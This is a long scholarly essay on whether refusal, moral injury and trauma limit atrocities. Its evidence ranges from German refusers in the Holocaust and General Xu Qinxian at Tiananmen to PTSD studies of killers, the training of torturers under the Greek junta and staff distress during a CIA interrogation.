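After the war, defendants often said that a man who refused would have been shot or sent to a concentration camp. Kitterman (1988), in *Those Who Said "No!"*, tested this claim against the records of West German investigations. He found 85 documented cases in which one or more Germans refused to take part in killing civilians or Soviet prisoners, and no proof that anyone lost his life for it. In 49 of them, the refuser suffered no bad consequences. The most common penalties were reprimands and threats that superiors did not carry out (15 cases) and transfers (14), many of them back to Germany. In seven cases the refuser lost rank or missed promotion. Superiors sent three men to combat units as punishment, and one of them died in action.

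A 1967 study by Herbert Jäger had reached similar results with 103 cases, many of them the same as Kitterman's. In 14 of these, witnesses had claimed that the refuser faced death, a camp or a punishment unit, but some of the claims proved false, and in others the punishment had a different cause. By the time Deseret News published *Not all died for trying to protect Jews*, Kitterman had 135 cases and had still found no one killed for refusing.

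If the SS had shot men for refusing to kill, the records would probably include such cases, even though the dead men could not have testified. Defence lawyers in hundreds of trials had every reason to look for one, since it would have supported their clients' claim of duress, and Browning notes that none ever found one.

The cases cannot be used to estimate p, because they include only the refusals that investigators happened to record and there is no count of the men who obeyed. Some rest on the refuser's own statement to prosecutors around 1960, when a former police officer had good reason to say he had refused. In 41 of the 85 cases the refuser gave no reason. In 23 he cited conscience, religion or common humanity, and in 15 he thought the order illegal.

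Two-thirds of the refusers were officers, which Kitterman attributes to their knowledge of military law and the chain of command. An officer can appeal to the superior of whoever gave him an order, or ask for the order in writing. Insisting on a written order did not always prevent the killing. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Ordinary Soldiers* describes a case from October 1941 in which an army battalion commander told his three company commanders to kill all the Jewish civilians in their areas. One complied at once and one reportedly refused. The third ignored the order until it came in writing, then told his first sergeant to carry out the shootings and withdrew to his office.

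Nikolaus Hornig, a police lieutenant and lawyer, was the only refuser in Kitterman's study who went to a concentration camp. In November 1941 his battalion commander ordered him to shoot 780 Soviet prisoners of war. Hornig refused, then gathered his men and told them that shooting defenceless people was a crime. An SS and police court convicted him of undermining the troops' fighting spirit, and he spent the rest of the war in Buchenwald, though he kept his rank and his officer's pay. Kitterman concludes that the authorities punished him for teaching his men that they could refuse illegal orders, while the refusal itself became secondary at his trials.

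Something similar happened to Friedrich Dern, who commanded a battalion of the Waffen-SS, the military branch of the SS. After one of his companies spent a day shooting Jews and Poles in the summer of 1941, he reported to Berlin that he would not let his men do it again. Within days the SS dissolved the battalion and scattered its companies. The SS reprimanded Dern and posted him to northern Norway, and by December he had a new command.

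### Who took the refuser's place

Kitterman followed the refusers more closely than the people they refused to kill, but the outcomes he gives for those people are usually grim. Bernhard Griese commanded a police battalion on the Lithuanian border. When the SD, the intelligence service of the SS, asked him for men to shoot Jews, he ordered his officers to provide nobody and travelled to Königsberg to get written backing from his superiors. By the time he returned, the SD had shot the 365 Jews without his men.

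Albert Battel, an army reserve officer, went further. In July 1942, at Przemyśl in southern Poland, he persuaded his commander to close the bridges over the river San to the SS, forced his way into the ghetto with his soldiers, and moved between 80 and 100 Jews to army headquarters. They escaped that roundup, but the army later had to give them up to the SS, with what Kitterman calls a "tragic" result. Of all these cases, this one came closest to saving lives because Battel used troops to obstruct the killers. If he had only kept his own men out of the way, the roundup would have gone ahead that day.

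Even the refusal of a whole organisation could fail. In the summer of 1941, Globocnik ordered an Order Police officer in occupied Poland to execute prisoners of war and Jews. The officer's superiors told him not to, saying that the police were not the SS's hangmen, and one of them later testified that Himmler himself agreed. If he did, the exemption had very little effect. That September, two detachments of an Order Police regiment helped to shoot 33,771 Jews in the ravine of Babi Yar at Kiev, and the following July another group of policemen under Globocnik arrived at Józefów.

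The same thing happened on a much smaller scale at a pit in Rovno, in western Ukraine. *The Good Old Days*, Klee, Dressen and Riess's collection of killers' testimony and documents, includes a statement by a man named Kiebach, a teleprinter engineer with Einsatzgruppe C. An officer had put him in a firing squad. After about five shots he began to feel unwell, as though he were in a dream, and could not continue. People laughed at him. A soldier from the regular army took his carbine and replaced him. Kiebach moved some fifty metres away, and nobody reprimanded him.

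Kiebach had an obvious reason to say that he had stopped early. But saying that he went unpunished did not help him in court, where a defendant would have preferred to claim that he had acted under threat, and being laughed at would be an odd thing to invent. If his account is true, another man replaced him in about the time it takes to hand over a rifle. That man came from a different organisation, so the pool of possible killers extended well beyond the Einsatzgruppe's own members.

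Another member of the Einsatzgruppen, Gustave Fix, said that many men became unable to carry out executions and had to be replaced, but that some could not get enough of it and often volunteered. Organisers planned for this turnover, rotated the squads and supplied them with alcohol. These accounts suggest that strain did remove men from the shooting squads and that the Germans replaced them quickly, at least in the units that left testimony. Refusal therefore fails the second test of a binding limit in nearly every case where the outcome is known, because refusers were not hard to replace.

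### Soldiers ordered against their own people

Regimes also order soldiers to fire on crowds of their own citizens. These soldiers share a language with the crowd and may have relatives in it. The crowd can also outnumber the troops and give soldiers who change sides somewhere to go.

China in 1989 shows that these conditions are not enough. On 18 May, after weeks of student protest in Tiananmen Square, the military leadership ordered General Xu Qinxian to send about 15,000 armed men from his 38th Group Army to Beijing to enforce martial law. He refused to lead them. Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025) reports that his 1990 trial was secret until a six-hour video appeared online on 25 November 2025. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* reports that two historians of the protests saw no reason to doubt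 that the video was genuine.

Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) records the exchanges in court. Xu had come from hospital to a conference room at the headquarters of the Beijing Military Region. He told his superiors that the protests were a mass political movement and needed a political solution. If they had to use force, the police should be enough, and if they had to use the field army, it should stay in the suburbs. He asked how anyone could carry out such a task when good people were mixed with bad, and the army with the common people. He warned that a commander who obeyed might turn out to be a sinner of history. When they insisted, he answered that those who had appointed him could also dismiss him.

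Then he passed the order to his army's political commissar over a secure telephone. He said that he disagreed with it and would not command, and according to the commissar he left the others to decide who would. In court he said he thought the unit should carry out the order but he was unwilling to take part himself. The defence stressed this, calling his conduct passive and pointing out that he had not obstructed the troops. He had reason to play down his defiance at trial, but the prosecution's witnesses agreed that he had conveyed the order.

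The 38th Army went to Beijing under another commander. Other officers also hesitated, and at least one divisional commander in another army refused to push his troops forward. But enough units advanced on the night of 3 to 4 June, and they killed at least hundreds of civilians.

Xu's 15,000 men were to make up 30% of an initial force of 50,000. If the army had refused with him, the leadership would have had to replace them within two days, and every other commander would have heard why. But Xu's refusal alone removed only one general, and the men below him already had their orders.

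The prosecutors still treated his example as dangerous. They read out foreign press reports about his refusal and leaflets from the square calling him a hero of democracy, and they argued that he had emboldened the protesters and made the troops' task harder. Like Hornig, he was in trouble partly for what others might learn from him.

### When refusal spreads

Most of the German refusers acted alone, so a fixed p describes their cases fairly well. Suppose instead that refusal spreads. Five men in a battalion of 500 refuse whatever the others do, and each refusal prompts on average k further refusals. While k is below 1, the total is about 5 / (1 − k). With k at 0.5, ten men refuse. With k at 0.9, about fifty do, and an officer can still manage without them. Once k reaches 1, refusal can spread through much of the battalion before it stops. A small change in how much men influence one another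 can therefore make the difference between a few excused individuals and a mutiny.

In Milgram's experiments, most volunteers who faced the experimenter alone carried on to the end, but 90% stopped when they sat among others who, by arrangement with the experimenter, refused to go on. The effect was large and in the expected direction, but the volunteers faced no punishment and would never see the experimenter again, so the figure can't be used to predict how many soldiers would refuse.

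Refusal has to be visible to spread. At Józefów ten or twelve men came forward only after one man had done so in front of everyone and Trapp had silenced the captain who was shouting at him. Once the men had split into groups, those who wanted to stop did so one at a time, by speaking quietly to a sergeant or hiding behind a truck. The reason a man gave also mattered. Saying that his nerves had failed gave his comrades no reason to stop, whereas Hornig's statement that the shooting was a crime applied to everyone who heard it. The Nazi authorities tolerated men who pleaded weak nerves but put Hornig in a camp. Leniency towards private refusers may even have helped the killing continue, because it removed the men most likely to cause trouble without a confrontation.

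Sympathy with the victims gives many men the same reason to refuse at the same time. It affected some of the policemen at Józefów. The man who asked to stop when he met the mother from Kassel had already shot somebody else, and Buchmann, explaining his refusal years later, mentioned that he had known many Jews through his business. But several other policemen remembered meeting Jews from Hamburg and Bremen that day, and the shooting went on. Years of propaganda and law had taught these men that a Jewish neighbour was not one of their own. Soldiers facing a crowd of students or striking workers have usually had no such preparation, though the regime may persuade them that the crowd are traitors or foreign agents.

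In Petrograd in 1917, a mutiny by soldiers helped bring down the tsar. On 26 February, by the calendar Russia then used, troops fired on demonstrators. The next morning men of a regiment that had done some of the shooting mutinied, other regiments of the garrison joined them, and within a week the tsar had abdicated. The soldiers' reluctance had not prevented the killings on the 26th, but it had an effect once they acted on it together, in the capital, with a crowd to join.

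Refusal also does more damage to a regime facing an uprising, because the regime has little time to respond. The Jews of Józefów were trapped, so if the whole battalion had refused on 13 July, Globocnik could have sent another unit the following week or waited for the railway line to Sobibor to reopen. A government with a crowd outside its ministries may have only a day or two to find replacements, and the soldiers who refused still have their weapons.

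## Psychological injury and habituation in people who kill

The men at Józefów who did not refuse went on killing for months, which may have harmed them psychologically. If killing makes enough people ill, an organiser loses men who never objected to their orders. How much this limits atrocity depends on how many fall ill, how soon, and whether others find killing easier with practice.

### Traumatic stress and moral injury

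Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) makes people relive a terrible event in memories and nightmares and avoid whatever reminds them of it. Many also become numb, or stay tense and alert as though still in danger. Most theories of PTSD deal with people harmed or threatened by someone else. Rachel MacNair, an American psychologist, introduced the term perpetration-induced traumatic stress for cases in which the sufferer helped cause the event. The person need not think he did anything wrong, so a killer who is proud of his work but cannot stop reliving it could have the condition.

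Moral injury involves a moral judgement. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay developed the idea in the 1990s from his work with Vietnam veterans. According to *Moral injury research at a crossroads*, he meant the damage that people in legitimate authority cause when they betray what is right. Shay's typical case was a soldier whose commanders had failed him.

Litz, Stein and colleagues (2009), in *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans*, extended the idea to soldiers' own acts. On their definition, a person risks moral injury by committing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about an act that violates deeply held moral beliefs. The soldier also has to notice the conflict between the act and his beliefs, at the time or later, and much depends on how he explains the act. If he blames a permanent flaw in his character, he feels shame and withdraws from other people, so he never hears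 anyone judge him less harshly. If he blames the pressures of a particular day in a war, the conflict eases and he can keep his old beliefs. On this theory, leaders who tell their men that the war left them no choice are offering the explanation that best protects a killer.

Post-traumatic stress and moral injury overlap, but a person can have one without the other. A guard who thinks his victims deserved to die may relive the killing for years without suffering moral injury. Moral injury can also affect people who hurt no one themselves, such as a clerk who learned of the shootings from the reports he typed.

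The DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, has no diagnosis of moral injury. In its September 2025 update, the association widened the category "Religious or Spiritual Problem" to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem". The Human Flourishing Program (2025), a Harvard group that worked on the proposal, announced that the manual "recognizes moral injury", which is true only in a loose sense. Peteet (2026) explains in *The Psychiatrist and the Moral Life* that the category has a code (Z65.8) for conditions that may need a clinician's attention but are not disorders. The category covers experiences that disrupt a person's understanding of right and wrong, or their sense that they, other people or institutions are good.

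Some of the people behind the proposal had also suggested, in *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* (VanderWeele, Wortham and colleagues, 2025), that especially severe and persistent cases might count as a disorder, though they accepted that this would need more work. The update does not include such a diagnosis. Because the new category also covers victims, witnesses and people who face painful dilemmas, clinical records that use it will not show how many killers suffer. The manual's text on PTSD is more specific, listing killing the enemy and being a perpetrator among the things that raise a soldier's risk.

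### Veterans who killed and veterans who did not

Soldiers who kill tend to see more fighting than those who don't, and fighting alone can make people ill. In one large study of British forces, people with high combat exposure had 2.7 times the odds of probable PTSD compared with those with low exposure, according to *Current perspectives on the mental health of UK military personnel and veterans*. A simple comparison of killers with non-killers would therefore mix the effect of killing with the effect of danger.

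MacNair (2002), in *Perpetration-Induced Traumatic Stress in Combat Veterans*, reanalysed the National Vietnam Veterans Readjustment Study, a government survey of a large random sample. Veterans who said they had killed had higher PTSD scores than those who said they had not. Those who said they had taken a direct part in atrocities also scored higher than those who had only seen them. Litz and colleagues report that, in the same analysis, veterans who had killed in light combat had more symptoms than veterans who had been through heavy combat without killing. If danger alone caused the symptoms, the heavy-combat group should have had more.

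Shira Maguen, a psychologist who works with veterans in San Francisco, returned to the same survey with colleagues in 2009. They estimated how many veterans had killed from a sample of about 1,200 men, and looked for lasting harm in 259 who had been clinically interviewed. After they adjusted for demographic differences and general combat exposure, killing was still associated with PTSD symptoms, dissociation (feeling cut off from oneself or one's surroundings), difficulty functioning in daily life, and violent behaviour. Maguen told UCSF (2009), where she also taught, that the effects of being in combat "faded in comparison" with those of killing.

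*Personal Involvement of U.S. Vietnam Veterans in Harming Civilians and Prisoners*, another analysis of the survey, reports that 13% of 254 clinically assessed men (only about 33) had harmed civilians or prisoners, and that this was one of the most important factors associated with PTSD. Psychiatric News' *Three Key Factors Interact to Increase PTSD Risk* reports that combat, vulnerability before the war and harming civilians each added to the risk. All these analyses used the same survey, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples would be.

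Maguen's team also studied screening data on 2,797 American soldiers who had returned from Iraq, 40% of whom said they had killed someone or been responsible for a death. Killing predicted PTSD symptoms, alcohol abuse, anger and relationship problems even after the researchers controlled for combat exposure. But *Disarming Ex-Combatants’ Minds* shows that the screening's combat questions asked only whether the soldier had been wounded, had seen dead bodies or had seen anyone killed. A soldier who had spent a year under mortar fire could give the same answers as one who had come across a single body. Some of the apparent effect of killing may therefore be an effect of danger.

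These studies give stronger evidence that a difference exists than of how large it is. Henning and Frueh, whose 1997 study Litz and colleagues describe, found that guilt about combat explained 30% of the variation in a combined score for reliving and avoidance, but only 8% of the variation in overall PTSD severity. After they controlled for guilt, combat exposure no longer predicted the outcome. In a separate analysis of 1,248 Vietnam veterans, guilt explained part of the link between exposure to atrocities and both PTSD and depression. If guilt causes much of the harm, the killers most at risk are those who think they did wrong. If convinced killers stay well, a regime loses little, because it keeps the people it would most want.

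Williamson and colleagues (2018) pooled the results of thirteen studies in the meta-analysis *Occupational moral injury and mental health* and found that potentially morally injurious events explained 9.4% of the variation in PTSD symptoms, 5.2% in depression and 2% in suicidality. The PTSD figure corresponds to a modest correlation of about 0.3. The events included betrayal and other people's misconduct as well as the respondents' own acts.

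The questionnaires behind such figures are also open to doubt. Litz (2025), in *Moral injury*, reviewed the field he had helped to start and called its science immature. The most widely used questionnaire asks whether something happened and whether it troubled the respondent, then adds the answers together. A high score can therefore mean more events or more distress, and the score is linked to PTSD partly because both involve distress. When researchers asked people about their traumatic experiences on two occasions, the answers also often changed, and the changes tracked their symptoms. A veteran who is doing badly may remember more of what he did, or judge it more harshly.

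Litz counted 2,569 publications since 2009 with "moral injury" in the title, of which 331 were peer-reviewed empirical studies. In two nationally representative surveys of American veterans, 10.8% to 18.8% reported transgressions of their own and 25.5% to 41.1% reported betrayal. Figures for moral injury among soldiers are therefore a poor guide to how many people have been injured by killing.

### Perpetrators in Rwanda and Congo

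Most of the Vietnam and Iraq veterans had killed armed enemies, if they had killed at all. People who took part in genocide are a closer match for an execution squad. *Recovery After Genocide* (Barnes-Ceeney, Gideon and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 302 men and women whom Rwanda had imprisoned for the 1994 genocide. More than two-thirds scored above the usual civilian cut-off for post-traumatic symptoms, and many had depression, anxiety and failing health.

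The killers' rate looks higher than the survivors'. *Prevalence of mental disorders, associated co-morbidities, health care knowledge and service utilization* reports PTSD in 27.9% of Rwandan genocide survivors and 3.6% of the general population. But the killers' rate is based on scores above a cut-off on a symptom list, which are easier to reach than a diagnosis, so these figures don't show that the killers suffered more than twice as often as their victims.

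*Mental Health 15 Years After the Killings in Rwanda* (Schaal et al., 2012) compared imprisoned perpetrators with a community sample of survivors. PTSD and anxiety were much more common among the survivors, while depression was nearly as common among the perpetrators. Because both groups were assessed in the same study, this comparison is more reliable than one between two surveys that used different methods. On this evidence, perpetrators were often unwell but less traumatised than survivors.

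Even the perpetrators' symptoms may not have come from killing. *Rwanda*, a study of survivors, former prisoners and their children, reports that two million people fled to neighbouring countries after the genocide, and that many who returned from the refugee camps went straight to prison, where releases began only in 2002. A prisoner who met researchers in 2009 might have lived through a civil war, a refugee camp and more than a decade in a crowded cell. His depression might have come from any of these, or from the prospect of staying in prison.

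*Posttraumatic stress disorder according to DSM-5 and DSM-IV diagnostic criteria* comes closer to separating the causes, because the researchers asked 95 former fighters in the Democratic Republic of Congo to name the most stressful event of their lives. Eighteen named violence they had committed themselves, and 13 of them (72%) met the criteria for PTSD, compared with 34 of the other 77 (44%). The average symptom scores were 24.2 and 16.2, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large by the usual standards of psychology.

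The comparison doesn't show how badly committing violence affects the average fighter, because the men who named their own violence were those whom it troubled most. Four out of five fighters named something else as the worst part of the war, most often seeing someone killed. The war had also put them in danger.

### Fighters who enjoy violence

Thomas Elbert and Roland Weierstall, psychologists who worked at the University of Konstanz, have studied fighters who describe violence as exciting. They call violence committed for pleasure appetitive aggression. It differs from reactive aggression, which is an impulsive response to a threat.

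In *The Thrill of Being Violent as an Antidote to Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Rwandese Genocide Perpetrators* (2011), Weierstall, Elbert and colleagues interviewed 269 prisoners accused or convicted of crimes in the genocide. As in other populations, prisoners who had experienced more types of trauma had worse PTSD symptoms. Those who had committed more types of offence reported more pleasure in violence, and those who reported more pleasure tended to have milder symptoms. The researchers suggested that enjoying violence protects fighters against trauma.

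The result fits the evidence on guilt, since a man who enjoyed an attack is less likely to feel guilty about it. But the researchers interviewed everyone once, many years after the genocide, so symptoms could also have shaped how people remembered the violence. Someone who has nightmares about an attack is unlikely to remember it as a thrill, whatever he felt that day. Prisoners also had reason to hide any pleasure, particularly if they hoped for release, and those who hid it may have exaggerated their suffering as well. That would produce the same pattern even if enjoying the violence protected no one.

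*Combat high or traumatic stress* reports that violent offending was associated with appetitive aggression but not with symptoms of traumatic stress. Maguen, by contrast, found that Vietnam veterans who had killed were both more traumatised and more violent afterwards. The two findings are compatible if killing makes some people ill and gives others a liking for violence. Neither suggests that injury makes people gentler. Litz and colleagues note that shame, which they consider central to moral injury, tends to bring anger and reduce empathy for others, so a killer's suffering may do nothing to protect later victims.

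The veteran studies and the research on appetitive aggression conflict less than they seem to. The veteran studies compare averages, and an average can rise because a minority suffers badly while others are unaffected or enjoy the violence. An organiser can let the worst affected go and keep the rest, so the variation among killers matters more to him than the average.

### How quickly killing becomes easier

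The fake-gun experiment left open whether distress at violence fades with repetition. Testing this on human victims would be unethical, so Andy Martens and colleagues used woodlice in *Killing Begets Killing* (2007). They told volunteers to drop the woodlice into what looked like a grinder. The machine was rigged so that the woodlice survived, but the volunteers believed they were killing them.

Martens and colleagues had people kill either a few bugs or a larger number as practice, then kill at their own pace for a fixed time. Among volunteers who felt some similarity between themselves and bugs, those who had killed more in practice went on to kill more in the second round. In a further experiment, among people given a larger practice round, those who then killed more felt better afterwards. The researchers explain this as self-justification. They argue that killing something that seems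 a little like oneself is uncomfortable, and that killing more makes the first killing seem acceptable. A 2010 follow-up concluded that practice at the physical task could not account for the whole effect.

If Martens is right, discomfort can push a person to keep killing, which is different from habituation and weakens the argument that reluctance limits atrocity. The experiments also match the testimony of killers who treated their disgust as something to overcome. But the volunteers killed bugs for a few minutes, with no smell or screams, and did not have to come back the next day. The results make escalation plausible, but they cannot show how common it is among people who kill people.

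During the Second World War, British and American intelligence secretly recorded German prisoners in their quarters. The historian Sönke Neitzel and the social psychologist Harald Welzer analysed the transcripts in *Soldaten* (2011). One air force officer said that on the second day of the invasion of Poland he disliked it when his bombs fell among houses, but by the third day he did not care, and by the fourth he was enjoying it. He also described chasing single soldiers across fields with machine-gun fire as entertainment before breakfast.

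Neitzel and Welzer used such stories to argue against the idea that war brutalises soldiers slowly, since many of the men they studied were ready for extreme violence almost at once. Unlike people testifying in court, the recorded prisoners were not trying to persuade a judge, but those who wanted to impress their cellmates had reason to exaggerate their nerve and leave out their nightmares. Some prisoners spoke with revulsion about mass shootings. The airman also killed from a cockpit, much farther from his victims than a member of a firing squad. If he told the truth about himself, his story shows that distress can vanish in three days, but not that it usually does.

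An American survey of soldiers in 2007, cited by Litz and colleagues, linked longer deployment to more unethical behaviour on the battlefield over the first ten months. Of the soldiers surveyed, 5% admitted mistreating civilians and 11% admitted damaging property unnecessarily. Litz and colleagues suggest that anger and frustration over losses build up and affect soldiers' decisions. If so, tired soldiers become more dangerous to civilians, at least for a while. The survey covered insults and property damage as well as physical mistreatment, so it is only indirect evidence about massacre.

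A unit can also seem to get used to killing when none of its members has changed. Suppose 100 men start work, and the 20 who are badly distressed obtain transfers within a month. The remaining 80 will look hardened to a visitor, even if each feels as he did on the first day. Telling habituation from this sorting requires following the same individuals over time, which the historical sources rarely allow. The distinction makes little difference to the death toll as long as the organiser can keep replacing those who leave until most of the unit can stand the work.

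### Illness after the campaign and breakdown during it

The Vietnam survey ran from 1986 to 1988, at least eleven years after the war ended. Schaal and colleagues assessed Rwandan prisoners about fifteen years after a genocide that lasted about three months. Whatever these people were suffering by then could not have prevented any killings in 1968 or 1994.

Litz and colleagues offer a reason why injury might come late. They argue that most soldiers can absorb what they do and see in war because their training, role, comrades and leaders help them make sense of it. Some struggle only once they have retired or are back with their families, away from people who share the military's view of what happened. If so, a killer would be most protected while he is still with his unit and still killing. This theory comes from clinicians who treat veterans, and they did not test it on perpetrators of massacres.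 It does fit the mechanism they propose, since comrades who approve of the killing also supply excuses that ease the inner conflict.

Some injury does start earlier. The Iraq data came from post-deployment screening, and soldiers who had killed already had more symptoms than the others when the Army assessed them on their return. But these soldiers had completed their tours, or enough of them to be screened. The data may leave out soldiers whom the Army sent home early after a collapse, and those cases would matter here. Symptoms also don't necessarily stop a soldier from killing, since someone who sleeps badly, drinks and shouts at his family can still fire a weapon.

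The model of killing capacity makes the difference in timing explicit. Suppose that a share s of the killers breaks down during a campaign of T days, and that each empty post takes g days to fill. If the gaps close before the campaign ends, the organiser loses a fraction s × g / T of the killing he could have done. Take 500 killers, a campaign of 100 days and a breakdown rate of 30%, with everyone affected collapsing on day 50:

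- If replacements arrive in ten days, the organiser loses 3% of his capacity.
- If no replacements arrive, the posts stand empty for the last 50 days and he loses 15%.
- If the same 150 people fall ill a year after the campaign, he loses nothing.

A study that interviewed all 500 people ten years later might find the same rate of illness in each case. High rates of PTSD among former killers are therefore very weak evidence about whether there was a shortage of killers. Figures from during the killing on sick reports, transfers and how long posts stayed empty would help.

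Evidence from ordinary soldiers only weakly supports the idea that psychological injury builds up steadily with time in the job. *A Meta-Analysis of Risk Factors for Combat-Related PTSD among Military Personnel* pooled nine studies of deployment length and found that longer deployments raised the odds of PTSD by 28%. Correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished reduced the estimate to 10%, with a margin of error that included no effect. Most deployed soldiers do not kill every day, so people who do might wear out faster, but there are no comparable figures for them.

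The wartime figure of 98% psychiatric casualties after sixty days probably exaggerates how soon a man who shoots prisoners would collapse. It does concern breakdown during service, but those soldiers were under fire and afraid of dying, and he is not. Litz and colleagues note that exposure to atrocities is associated with reliving and avoidance, but apparently not with the constant alertness that they trace to prolonged fear for one's life.

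Some perpetrators broke down during the killing, as Kiebach and Fix described. Both belonged to the Einsatzgruppen, whose shooters left the fullest record of strain. German leaders discussed that strain while the killing was under way.

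## Torturers and executioners

Police torturers and prison execution teams do work similar to that of the Einsatzgruppen and the police battalions, but as a regular job, sometimes for decades, rather than during a single war. Their groups are so small that it can be hard to fill in for a member who breaks down. Torturers also spend hours or days with a victim, whereas the policemen at Józefów spent minutes. If repeated cruelty at close quarters wears people out, these groups should be among the first to show it.

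### The strain of torturing

Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist who supported Algerian independence, treated both Algerians and French policemen during the war of 1954 to 1962. One of the policemen was a 28-year-old whose superiors had sent him because of his behaviour. A few months earlier he had joined a unit fighting the National Liberation Front, the main independence movement, and he was soon interrogating prisoners almost full time. He told Fanon that their screams had made him laugh at first. Now he heard them at home, and even in the summer heat he closed the shutters and stuffed cotton in his ears. He said he would resign if he was not transferred to France.

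Fanon put the officer on sick leave. While waiting for an appointment, the officer came across one of his victims in the hospital grounds and had a panic attack. The victim recognised him, thought he had come to take him back to police headquarters, and tried to kill himself. The officer later returned to France on medical grounds.

Another patient was a 30-year-old police inspector who sometimes tortured for ten hours at a stretch. He had begun to hit his children, including a baby of twenty months, and he went to Fanon after beating his wife and tying her to a chair. The police refused him sick leave and he did not want a psychiatrist's certificate, so Fanon treated him while he kept working. He knew that the interrogations were making him ill but did not intend to give them up, and he asked Fanon to help him torture without guilt or behavioural problems.

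One of Fanon's patients left the interrogation rooms after a breakdown, and somebody else presumably took his place. Another, an inspector, became violent at home, but his distress did not reduce the torture at all. Fanon saw only policemen who sought help or whose superiors sent them, so his cases can't show how common such distress was. He also had a political reason to show that colonial war damaged the colonisers, though he would have had little need to invent a patient who wanted to torture with less distress.

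The inspector said the work was so tiring because some policemen kept going longer than they should have. They took turns, but each man believed that the prisoner was about to talk and did not want a colleague to get the credit. When their fists gave out, they brought in colonial soldiers, whom the inspector called "the Senegalese". He complained that these men were worse at getting information because they hit either too hard or not hard enough.

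Darius Rejali, a political scientist who studies torture, said in an interview for Willamette Week's *Darius Rejali* that burnout was a bigger problem among torturers than PTSD. He said that torturers with strong ideological or religious commitments seemed to have little or no difficulty, and he suspected that torturers from democracies were more prone to guilt. Torture has a low r in the formula for killing capacity, since one victim can occupy several people for days. Fatigue should therefore hamper a torture unit more than a firing squad. But a police force that tortures for information usually has far fewer victims than an organiser of genocide, so it can manage with a small staff.

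A study of Brazilian policemen supports part of this comparison. For *Violence workers*, Huggins, Haritos-Fatouros and Zimbardo (2002) interviewed 23 policemen, 14 of whom had directly tortured or murdered people during three decades that included the military regime of 1964 to 1985. In the review *Torturers, Killers, and Their Work*, Rejali singled out the book's findings on burnout. Members of death squads suffered less stress from their work than torturers did. Men who stayed on good terms with colleagues, relatives and friends outside the police coped better than the rest. Secrecy helped to keep the violence going but made it harder for the men to cope.

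If secrecy both hides torture and harms the torturers, letting them talk to outsiders might keep them healthier but would also expose what their service is doing. The Brazilian police seem to have tolerated the burnout. Some policemen committed a few acts of violence and went back to ordinary life, while others rose to train newcomers or run death squads. So the force could lose many torturers and still have experienced men to teach new ones.

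Fourteen perpetrators are too few to give a reliable rate of burnout, and it is unknown how typical they were. Brazil had held no trials, so the researchers had no official list of perpetrators. According to the Perpetrator Studies Network, Huggins found the men through human rights groups' lists of known perpetrators and through associates who named them. The interviews ended early because the researchers feared for their safety. Former torturers in Brazil also had good reason to stay silent or to present themselves as victims of their work, but it is not obvious why this would lead torturers to exaggerate their strain more than killers did.

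### Making torturers out of conscripts

A regime that loses torturers has to produce new ones. The best account of how this can be done comes from Greece under the military junta of 1967 to 1974. *The Education of a Torturer* (Gibson and Haritos-Fatouros, 1986) draws on the testimony that 21 former military policemen gave at their trials in 1975 and on Haritos-Fatouros's later interviews with 16 of them. The men were conscripts, and the researchers found no sign of delinquent or disturbed behaviour before their military service.

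The army first chose recruits who were physically strong and came from anticommunist families. In basic training, instructors kicked and flogged them, made them run until they collapsed, and had them swear obedience on their knees. Daly reports in *The ordinary people who are capable of evil* that one graduate told Haritos-Fatouros the instructors had wanted "tools". The recruits also learned that they belonged to an elite and that prisoners were "worms".

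The army then introduced them to torture in steps. New men carried food to the prisoners' cells, then stood guard while veterans tortured. Veterans occasionally told them to hit a prisoner. Later they joined group beatings before using other methods themselves. The final appointment as a warder or chief torturer came suddenly, so that the man had no time to think about it. Torturers had privileges such as free meals and the use of cars, and often got leave after forcing a confession. An officer also warned that anyone who helped a prisoner would take the prisoner's place and be flogged by the whole platoon. Unlike the German policemen who declined to shoot, these conscripts had grounds to fear physical punishment.

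This elaborate training is only weak evidence that the junta expected reluctance, because Gibson and Haritos-Fatouros found the same steps in the training of American Marines and Green Berets, and armies also use harsh training to build discipline and loyalty. A man on trial for torture also has a reason to claim that his training destroyed his will. The interviews are less open to this doubt because they took place after the trials, when many of the men had already served their sentences.

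Neither the trial testimony nor the interviews show how many recruits failed the training or refused to torture, because they covered only men who had become torturers. The army could probably replace those it lost, since each intake of conscripts brought new candidates. Former torturers reported nightmares, irritability and depression, but only after the dictatorship fell in 1974, too late for these symptoms to limit its use of torture.

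Trained torturers can also pass on their skills to other countries. Collard (2023), in *'Nothing is Lost, Everything is . . . Transferred'*, reports that French officers with experience of torture in Indochina and Algeria began advising the Argentine army in 1957. Their methods influenced the dictatorship of 1976 to 1983, whose soldiers kidnapped, tortured and murdered between 9,000 and 30,000 people. Collard also reports that public outcry over torture in Algeria helped to bring down France's Fourth Republic. French torture there ended when Algeria became independent in 1962. Some torturers had broken down, as Fanon's officer did, but the French state does not seem to have run out of men willing to torture.

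### Distress at a CIA prison

Most torturers describe their strain long after the event, but staff at a secret CIA prison, thought to have been in Thailand, wrote about theirs in August 2002, during the interrogation of Abu Zubaydah. The agency had captured him that March and believed he was hiding knowledge of planned al-Qaeda attacks. The staff's messages appear in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Study on the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), and UC Davis' *The Interrogation of Abu Zubaydah* reproduces the relevant part of the study's summary.

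CIA headquarters approved the interrogation on 3 August. Only two contractors, both psychologists, were to have contact with the prisoner, while the other staff watched. From the next day the contractors kept him under almost continuous pressure. They waterboarded him, which makes the victim feel he is drowning. They also shut him in a coffin-sized box for a total of 266 hours and in a much smaller one for 29 hours.

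The other staff soon objected. On 5 August someone wrote that the scene was "visually and psychologically very uncomfortable". Three days later, staff reported that a session had deeply affected everyone, some to the point of tears, and that most seemed to think they should not go much further. Someone warned in a message that nobody could guarantee how much longer the group would hold up. On 9 August staff expected two or perhaps three people to ask for a transfer if the interrogation continued.

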